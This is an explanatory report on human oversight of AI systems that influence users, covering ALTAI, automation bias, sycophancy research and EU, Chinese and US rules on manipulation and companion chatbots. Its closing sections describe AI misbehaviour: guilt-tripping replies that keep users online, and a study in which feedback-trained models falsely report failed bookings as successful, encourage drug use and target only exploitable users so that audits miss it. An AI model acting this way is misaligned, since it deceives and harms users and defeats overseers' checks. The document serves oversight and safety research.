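# Human oversight of AI systems that steer users: monitoring for manipulation, attachment and addictive use

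## Working out what needs oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is work that an organisation deliberately assigns to people, who monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Researchers have studied such work for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, where the usual worry is that a machine will fail while its operator isn't paying attention. But a system that steers people, such as a video feed, a symptom checker or a companion chatbot, can mislead someone or leave them unable to stop using it even when it works as its developers intended.

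The end-user is the person who uses such a system and whose choices, beliefs or feelings it may influence. An overseer is a different person, whom the organisation has assigned to monitor the system and who can intervene. The organisation may be the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, the deployer, which uses it under its own authority, or both.

Many people already take personal matters to these systems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a human, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from one.

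### How a system guides a choice

Ranking is the most familiar way that AI systems steer users. A video service has far more videos than anyone could look through, so software selects a handful. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises an analysis of this mechanism by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman. The recommender uses the signals it has about a user (location, time, past viewing, ratings) to pick the videos with the highest expected click rate, then learns from what the user does next. Its reward depends on the user's actions, even if the user later regrets watching. Clicks that result from a weakness can teach the system to appeal to that weakness again, and the researchers think this feedback loop could lead to addictive and compulsive behaviour. Their analysis models how the loop could work but does not measure how often it occurs.

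Other systems recommend a decision. A patient enters symptoms into a symptom checker, receives advice about what may be wrong, and decides whether to see a doctor. The patient makes the final choice, but the system has already done most of the reasoning. A recommendation can influence people even on a task that anyone could do unaided. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer and could revise their own. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

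Conversational systems can influence users without presenting a list of options or making an explicit recommendation. When someone describes a quarrel with a partner to a chatbot and asks what to do, the chatbot influences them through what it brings up, which facts it treats as important and whether it takes their side. This influence builds over many turns. One risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. An overseer can compare a ranking with other possible rankings, and a medical recommendation with the eventual diagnosis, but has no correct answer to compare with advice about a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues likewise say that an external standard of truth is hard to find when assessing sycophancy in personal advice.

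### The questions in ALTAI

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* gives organisations a questionnaire on these effects. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that the European Commission set up in 2018, published it in July 2020. It covers seven requirements, including privacy and accountability. The questions that matter for systems that steer people are under the first requirement, human agency and oversight. The table paraphrases these questions and adds what the organisation still has to decide for each one.

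| Matter | What the group asks | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Could end-users come to over-rely on the system, and do procedures exist to avoid it? | How much reliance is too much |
| Other interference | Could the system interfere with the end-user's decision-making in any other unintended and undesirable way? | Which influences are undesirable |
| Simulated social interaction | Does the system simulate social interaction with or between end-users or subjects (the people it affects)? | What follows from a yes; there is no follow-up question |
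| Attachment | Does the system risk creating attachment, and do measures exist for the consequences if it becomes disproportionate? | Disproportionate to what |
| Addictive behaviour | Does the system risk stimulating it, and has the organisation taken measures to minimise the risk? | How to tell addiction from frequent use |
| Manipulation | Does the system risk manipulating behaviour, and has the organisation taken measures to mitigate that? | Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins |
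| Detection and response | Do mechanisms exist to detect undesirable effects on people and respond to them? | Which effects to look for, and how many cases a mechanism may miss |
| Stop procedure | Does a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely exist? | Who may use it, and on what evidence |

The glossary does not define attachment, addiction or manipulation, so an organisation needs to define them before it can answer. For oversight purposes, manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgment or exploiting its weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons. Attachment is an emotional bond with a system, and it may be harmless or even good for the person. It becomes emotional overreliance when the person's reliance is compulsive, exclusive or damaging to their autonomy. Use is addictive when a person struggles to control it and continues despite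 harm. Long hours alone do not show that use is addictive.

The larger gap is that ALTAI has no thresholds, no metrics of its own and no test of whether a measure is adequate. In the safety section, the group asks whether the organisation has defined risk metrics and risk levels, but leaves the organisation to define them. A company could add a line to its terms of service advising moderation and truthfully report that it had taken measures to minimise the risk of addiction. The group calls ALTAI a self-assessment tool and does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the requirements. An organisation also has to find out its legal duties separately.

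An online version turns the answers into a diagram and a set of recommendations. According to the group's instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, the results rest on the organisation's own assessment, and only the organisation can see them. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, credit the group with moving the debate from principles to procedures, but they object that organisations assess themselves and that the tool does not make clear how much each question contributes to the score. They also note that it does not weigh risk, so software that allocates aeroplane seats faces the same standard as software that flies the aeroplane. The scores may also be uninformative. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports a self-assessment in which the system scored lower on human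 agency and oversight than on most other requirements, but the tool gave no recommendation for improving that score.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, wants organisations to track how well oversight itself performs. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes error detection rates, how often operators override the system, their reaction times, and a fixed sampling rate for auditing logs, with 10% as an example. It sets no pass mark for any of these. The checklist is written for cases where a staff member accepts or rejects a machine's decision about someone else. Override frequency has no obvious meaning for a companion chatbot, because the only person accepting or rejecting anything during the conversation is the user it is influencing.

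### Where people stand in relation to the system

ALTAI defines three terms that most discussions of oversight use. Human-in-the-loop means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI considers neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that humans can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. Human-in-command, the widest of the three, means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide whether, when and how to use it. The group's rule of thumb is that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

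These terms describe what a human overseer can do but do not specify who the overseer is. A company could therefore count its own customer as the human in the loop, because the customer can reject every suggestion.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate effort to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the presence of an overseer is not enough to show that it works. It counts as deliberate only if somebody designates the overseers, trains them and gives them a place in the organisation. An end-user who happens to notice that a chatbot has become manipulative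 is therefore not exercising oversight in this sense.

Along with the definition, the paper separates the task from the layer that oversees it. In its hospital example, the task layer consists of software that highlights suspected bleeding in a head scan, the radiologist who reads the scan with its help, and the hospital's protocols. The oversight layer consists of a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, a safety officer who watches for decline in the software's performance, the tools they use and the time the hospital allows them. The paper divides this layer further into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Organisational rules and pressures belong to the task layer, so an overseer may have to intervene against a sales target as well as a model.

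Applying this scheme to consumer products instead of hospitals requires care. It describes roles, not individuals, and allows one person to be both user and overseer. A radiologist, for example, uses the tool and overrides it when it errs. The radiologist can do both because they have the scan, years of training and a professional duty to disagree. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on a service whose main activity is talking with the public. Someone asking a chatbot for comfort has nothing like the scan to check its answers against.

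### Why the end-user's final choice is no safeguard

Giving a person the final say protects them only if their judgment is reasonably independent of the system. Even professionals struggle to maintain that independence. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The publication also describes how police officers in Durham frequently followed an algorithm's risk score when choosing between custody and rehabilitation, although the decision was formally theirs. The EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were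 operating autonomously. The EDPS was writing about staff, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to a member of the public with no training and no second opinion.

The system can also determine which options the user has to choose from. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examines people writing with an opinionated AI assistant. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the paper points out that they could evaluate only the ideas the assistant showed them. This study does not strictly establish causation. Two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, provide firmer evidence. Participants wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete, and the attitudes they reported afterwards moved toward the assistant's position. The information scientist Mor Naaman told Science News that few people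 realise this is happening to them (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

Warning writers that AI can distort their opinions may not change how they use its text. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up notice before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some of the notices told them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. No version of the notice reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's text (23% did so with no warning) or how often they strictly preferred it to their own (58%), and they continued to endorse it as a reflection of their views.

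Flattery further distorts the evidence, because it changes how users rate the system as well as how they judge themselves. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. Its users ended up about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the same series of experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company choosing between the two versions by customer satisfaction would therefore have picked the sycophantic one. The direction of the ratings is more certain than how long the effect lasts or whether people act on it, because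 the experiment measured intentions after a single conversation.

End-users' opinions still have some value. In the experiment with the faces, people stood by their own answer in about two-thirds of disagreements. A complaint of feeling manipulated gives the company a reason to investigate, though a user's delight is no reason to stop checking.

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that regulators have overlooked this problem because they picture oversight in professional settings, such as a clinician approving a diagnosis, while most people meet AI in recommendation systems and social media feeds. Xie and Cullen argue that current rules seem to be written as if the public already had the discernment to choose well. They propose teaching this discernment at every level of education. That may help in the long run, and testing a pop-up notice doesn't show what years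 of schooling could do. But the proposal is still theoretical, and a company with a product on the market this year cannot rely on it.

### An example service

A hypothetical company offers a general-purpose assistant funded by subscriptions. The assistant's 1 million weekly users hold 5 million conversations a week with it. They ask it to compare phones, to say whether they should accept a job offer, and to keep them company after a bad week, so the same product ranks options, recommends decisions and converses. In answering ALTAI's questions, the company would have to say that the assistant simulates social interaction, and it could not honestly rule out over-reliance or attachment.

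The company cannot put a human in the loop of every exchange. At five minutes per conversation, reading them all would take about 417,000 hours a week, or some 10,400 people working full time, and most reviewers would reach a conversation after it had ended. Realistically, the company can have people on the loop, who monitor samples and aggregate data and can change the design, and people in command, who can decide that the assistant should not offer companionship.

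Subscription renewals need monitoring as much as the assistant's replies do. Renewal is an engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product, and the company will track it closely because its income depends on it. A customer may renew because the assistant is useful or because he can no longer manage an evening without it, and the payment records don't show which. Averages easily hide the second kind of customer. If a product has a million weekly users, a harm to one in a thousand would affect 1,000 people every week but barely change the average satisfaction score.

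## Finding out which legal duties apply

The legal duties that ALTAI does not cover depend on what the system does, who can use it and where those people are. It makes sense to answer these questions in that order, because the system's function determines which laws could apply, and the users and their locations narrow the list.

The organisation should describe the system's function by its features, not its product name. These include whether it ranks content, recommends a decision or makes one, and whether it imitates a person or remembers earlier conversations. Small differences in features can change which duties apply. An AI companion that detects sadness in a user's voice may count as an emotion recognition system, which the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk. One that infers sadness from typed words does not, because the definition covers only biometric data. The definition also applies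 to oversight tools, so a company that adds voice analysis to find distressed users could face stricter rules.

A minimum age in the terms of service is poor evidence of who uses a product. Most services set it at 13, according to *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* (Olunrewaju). But in a YouGov survey described in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026), 40% of French 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly. Parents' estimates put the share at 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

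The number of users matters too, and the thresholds differ widely by place. The hypothetical assistant with a million weekly users is far below the EU's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users for very large platforms. If it offered companionship in China, it would need a safety assessment at 100,000 monthly users.

| Law | Trigger | Required monitoring | Required human role | Status in December 2026 |
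|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Manipulation or exploitation that distorts behaviour, with actual or likely significant harm | None specified | None specified | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system is high-risk | Deployer monitors operation and keeps logs | Competent overseers who can override or stop the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
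| AI Act, Article 50(1) | The system interacts directly with people | None; users must know that it is an AI | None specified | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | None specified in the article | A person who can reconsider the decision | Applies since May 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A designated platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Risk assessment at least once a year | Independent compliance officers, under Article 41 | In force |
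| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | A companion or general chatbot that minors can access | Risk assessment before release, monitoring afterwards | Depends on the final text | Proposal only |
| China's measures on human-like services | Continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality, offered to the public in China | Signs of distress and dependence, length of continuous use | Staffing suited to the service; contact with a guardian or emergency contact in a crisis | In force since 15 July 2026 |
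| California SB 243 | A chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Crisis protocol; annual reports from July 2027 | None specified | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | A system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | None specified | In force since 5 November 2025 |

The laws that clearly require a human overseer were mostly written for decisions about people, such as hiring or credit. The laws on AI companions mostly require notices, crisis protocols and design limits, so a company can comply with several of these companion laws without appointing anyone to watch how its product affects users over time.

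### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The EU has no legal framework specific to AI companions (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, for the European Parliament's research service), but several general laws may cover them. The AI Act contains the most direct prohibition.

Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all of the following conditions are met. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

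Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The system must again materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness is not a listed ground, so a regulator would have to tie it to one that is.

Suppose an AI companion tells a man who wants to log off that leaving will hurt its feelings, and he stays for another hour. The message is arguably manipulative and he might not have stayed without it, but one lost hour is hardly significant harm, though a year of such evenings might be. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, says in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) that the ban is of limited use against companions, because the forbidden practices are ill-defined and the harm requirement often excludes psychological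 harm. The second criticism overstates the law's limits, because the recitals, which guide its interpretation, mention psychological health and, for vulnerable people, harms that accumulate over time. Proving harm is the greater difficulty, since a regulator has to separate the companion's effects from those of the unhappiness that led the man to it.

An effect on behaviour is enough for both bans, so good intentions are not a complete defence. It is still debatable whether the word "purposefully" covers a technique that a model learned in training without anyone choosing it. Neither ban explicitly requires monitoring, but a company that never looks for such effects cannot know whether it complies.

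### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. This last requirement protects only the overseer's judgment and has no counterpart for an end-user who comes to rely on a chatbot for every decision.

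Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and to keep its logs for at least six months. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that deployers control much of what makes oversight work in practice, including how long reviewers have for each case and how the organisation measures their productivity.

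Most companion chatbots and entertainment feeds fall outside these articles. A system is high-risk mainly if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product and needs outside assessment. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. It includes software that employers use to rank job applicants, but not an assistant that advises an applicant on whether to take the job, even if that advice affects the applicant more. A symptom checker may be high-risk because it qualifies as a medical device. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the annex, but the final law left them out.

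The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the oversight duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. An organisation that expects to be covered can use the time to train overseers, but until the relevant date it cannot cite Article 14 as a duty that already applies.

Article 50(1) applies to far more chatbots. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them to inform users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. It addresses deception about what the user is talking to, but not compulsive use, since a person can know that a companion is software and still be unable to stop using it.

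### Automated decisions and very large platforms

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or explicit consent, the person can demand human intervention. DLA Piper notes that European data protection authorities expect the human involved to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

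This rule usually doesn't cover advice, because the end-user makes the decision. The EU's Court of Justice read the rule more broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that an automated credit score can itself be a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. But in that case a company relied on a score about someone else, so the judgment doesn't establish that a chatbot's advice becomes a decision about the user when the user relies on it.

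The Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses addictive feeds more directly. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their design and algorithms at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious negative consequences for physical and mental well-being, and the recitals mention interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its recommender. The company must also have compliance officers who are independent of its operations and have enough authority and resources. These officers have some influence over the product, but the law does not require them to read individual cases.

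Smaller platforms have duties towards children under Article 28, which requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. Platforms run by micro or small enterprises are exempt. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 run to more than 60 pages and recommend measures including private accounts by default and changes to recommender systems (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

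Standalone chatbots don't fit well into the DSA's categories. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, but conversations with a chatbot are private. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine instead. MLex's *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* describes a regulatory grey area under both the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act. In a May 2026 presentation, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026) asked the EU to designate large standalone chatbots as very large search engines and to add online chatbots as a separate category when it reviews the DSA in 2027.

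### The proposed EU KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026, and it is not yet binding. The Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* invites comments, and the European Parliament and the Council can still change or reject the proposal. Article 14 matters more for overseers of chatbots than the limit on children under 15 opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. Much of the public debate concerns that limit, which the Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* summarises.

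*Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes what that article would require. Providers of companions and general conversational chatbots accessible to minors would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a system could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release and continue monitoring afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring. A chatbot inside a social network, video platform or game could not switch on automatically or appear prominently, and minors would have to be given an easy way to opt out.

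The proposal leaves the boundary between attachment and dependency to providers. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. Each message may look harmless on its own, but months of them might lead the child to rely on the companion at the expense of relationships with people. Article 14 also does not expressly cover model training, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like replies that make a system feel like a friend. Those replies could persist even if a provider removed every feature labelled "friend".

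The memory rule can conflict with a child's safety, and the safety exception only partly resolves this. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts in the evening and the system no longer has access to that conversation by morning, it lacks context it may need. The provider has to decide in advance which memories are necessary for safety, and someone has to check that this category does not grow to cover everything.

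### China's measures on human-like services

China has the most detailed rules now in force. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation of the official text by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, gives their requirements article by article.

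The Measures apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by simulating a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication. They do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistance, education or scientific research unless these involve such interaction. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers it unlikely that offshore providers are covered.

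Article 8 bans excessive pandering to users that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and damages their lawful interests. Both definitions include harm, as the EU's Article 5 does, but Article 8 omits the word "significant". Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. An engagement target in a product plan could therefore become evidence about compliance.

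The required monitoring works at several levels of urgency:

- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time, in the conversation or with a pop-up.
- When it finds signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind the user prominently that an AI is generating the content.
- When it finds extreme emotion, it must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
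- When a user clearly shows a threat to life, such as an act of self-harm, or faces or has suffered a major loss of property, it must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

Secondary accounts of the two-hour reminder are unreliable. Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) both limit it to users who already show signs of dependence. In the translated text, the reminder is in a separate sentence and applies to any user. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026), an article from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, also describes it without that condition. A company that relied on the narrower summaries would fail to remind most of the users the rule covers.

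Other duties affect oversight more directly. Providers need staff and technical measures suited to the type and size of the service and the characteristics of its users. They must let people leave easily and may not prolong a conversation to keep them from leaving. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. A provider must file a safety assessment at launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider identifies and handles crises. The text does not require a person to take over a conversation in a crisis, so a provider could automate much of the response, but it would still need someone to judge whether the response works.

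China has had separate rules for recommenders since 2022. Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must offer a mode for minors that limits content and usage time, according to 解, 任 and 周 (2026) in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*.

### State laws and federal bills in the United States

Companion chatbots in the United States fall mainly under state law. California's SB 243 defines them as systems with adaptive, human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also maintain and publish a protocol on suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a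 break. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals and protocols to the state each year, but these reports will not measure users' dependence on the chatbots.

New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services. They must also state that the user isn't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. Unlike California's timed reminder, New York's applies to adults as well. Connecticut's SB 5, a wide-ranging 2026 bill on online safety and AI, includes companion chatbots. An organisation with users there should confirm which parts have taken effect.

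*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and several federal ones as of August 2026. One federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, would let parents set time limits and disable rewards and push notifications. The CHAT Act would protect minors from sexual content and harmful behaviour by AI companions, and the GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions at all. A bill creates no duty until it becomes law, so a compliance plan should list these bills separately from the state laws. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in September 2025 it opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies.

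### General assistants used as companions

The most common objection to these laws is that they classify systems by type of service, while people also use general assistants as companions. 张 (2026) makes this objection to China's Measures in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, arguing that a chatbot sold for answering questions can become a companion after weeks of late-night conversation, and that its replies depend on prompts and context, whatever the provider calls it. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* adds that general assistants also have the properties that produce dependency, such as implied emotions and sycophancy.

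张 supports this with a review of 71 news articles describing 36 mental health crises linked to chatbots, and reports that ChatGPT accounted for 71.8% of the known cases. No whole number of cases out of 36 or fewer gives that percentage, but 51 of the 71 articles does, so the figure probably measures press coverage. ChatGPT also has so many users that it would appear often in such reports even if it were no riskier per user than a dedicated companion. Still, the review shows that serious cases do involve general assistants, which makes it hard to defend exempting all general assistants.

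A law's wording determines whether it covers general-purpose chatbots. The AI Act's high-risk list largely misses them because it depends on intended purpose. The UK government's plan to keep children away from chatbot features designed for sexually explicit interaction may also prove narrow. The law firm CMS reports critics' concern that a ban based on a sexual or romantic primary purpose would miss general companion apps, where users create their own characters. California's definition reaches further because it covers chatbots based on what they can do, and it exempts productivity tools only if they are used solely for that purpose. The KIDS Act would put the same duties on general chatbots and companions, which Roeingh observes would give the distinction little legal significance.

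China's experience counts against the simplest form of the objection. The makers of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, all general assistants, withdrew companion or custom-agent features around the date the Measures took effect. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报), the computer scientist Sang Jitao linked the withdrawals at Doubao and Qwen to long-term memory and role-setting, which can create continuing emotional interaction. A law on companions therefore changed general products, but only some of their features, and people can still confide in the plain assistants that remain.

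The law also doesn't define when interaction becomes "continuing". 张 asks whether it means daily use or a settled sense of relationship. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the Measures don't make clear who counts as a provider and use only one criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They want regulators to consider users' mental condition as well. That would fit the risk better than age alone, but providers would have to find out which users are unwell, and would then hold very sensitive data about them.

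### The case against broad rules

Wider definitions also have drawbacks. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies, including age checks for everyone and vague definitions of harm. Her alternatives include parental controls, targeted safeguards for conversations about suicide, and an optional flag that parents set once on a child's device.

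Her concern about age checks has some support from China. 钟 found that companion apps including EVE and MoMood now require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Many people use a companion because they can talk to it privately, and some will not give these details in order to use one. Her advice not to "scapegoat" sycophancy is less convincing, given the effect Cheng and colleagues measured on people's willingness to repair a relationship.

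Broad definitions also cover products that pose little risk. Frei, Kartheuser and Sparzynski warn in *Leveling Up Regulation* that the CHAT Act's definition could treat fairly harmless games as emotional companions and impose heavy compliance costs on their makers. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock similarly warns that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new duties in Europe. The burden depends on the duty. Telling users that a character is an AI costs a game studio very little, whereas monitoring thousands of players for emotional dependence could cost more than the game earns. It would be reasonable to apply the cheap duties widely and reserve the expensive ones for systems whose features or actual use suggest sustained emotional reliance.

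Exempting small companies is a cruder way to limit the cost. 张 thinks small developers without substantial funding would find it nearly impossible to combine behavioural monitoring with human review, and the KIDS Act's exemption from monitoring after release would spare them that expense. But dependence may take months to develop, and a firm with a dozen employees can run a companion app for many teenagers.

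## Testing for manipulation before release

The AI Act's bans on manipulation apply to companies of every size, but the Act contains no test for detecting manipulation. A company has to write its own test and run it before release.

### Four questions about a reply

A tester can look for manipulation by asking what methods a reply uses to influence the user, whether the user could recognise them, whose interests they serve, and what the user believes or does differently afterwards.

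Suppose someone asks the hypothetical assistant about a job offer and later says good night. The table applies the four questions to three possible replies.

| | "It pays 8% more but adds 90 minutes of commuting, and you said evenings matter most. I'd decline." | "Your instincts are amazing. Trust them and take it!" | "Leaving already? I'll be all alone." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Facts and the user's own priorities | Praise that has nothing to do with the offer | Guilt, and an unsupported claim that the assistant gets lonely |
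| Could the user recognise them? | Yes, and could check them | Often not, because agreement feels like good advice | Usually, though politeness may still keep the user there |
| Whose interest? | The user's | The company's, if praise brings the user back | The company's, if it profits from use |
| What changes? | Possibly the decision | Confidence rises without any new reason | The user stays longer than intended |

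Whether a reply is manipulative depends on the method it uses to influence the user. The reasoned recommendation could change the user's life far more than the other two replies, but it isn't manipulative because it works through reasons that the user can reject. Using guilt to keep someone online until they calmed down would still be manipulative, despite the good purpose, because it would bypass their judgment.

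*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws a similar distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, because it undermines a person's ability to reason, but it does outcome harm only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a reply can fail the company's test without breaking the law.

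Flattery is the hardest of the three to classify, because people sometimes deserve praise. A tester can check for it by changing the facts. If the assistant praises the user's instincts just as warmly when the new employer is close to bankruptcy, its praise does not depend on the offer. For a quarrel, the tester can tell the same story from the partner's side and see whether the assistant now agrees with the partner.

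### How reward produces manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but a system can pick up manipulative habits that nobody chose. With a chatbot, this takes four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to many users, and its replies vary partly by chance.
2. Users give some replies a thumbs up, or simply keep chatting, and the company counts this as reward.
3. Training makes replies of the rewarded kind more likely.
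4. The company releases the updated chatbot and collects new reactions.

If people approve of flattery more than candour, each round of training on their feedback makes the model more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used feedback from simulated users to train a small model that had already had safety training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, because users disliked hearing about errors. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

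The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users willing to reward such replies. The model learned to recognise those users from clues in the conversation and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Random checks could easily miss this. If a model gave harmful replies to only half of that 2%, a tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 37% chance of seeing no harmful replies. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also found no difference between this model and the original.

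Fixes sometimes made the problem harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success and instead began to discourage users from travelling, for example by questioning the weather at their destination. The models' written reasoning almost always described harmful replies as good for the user, so a tester who searched it for bad intentions would find few.

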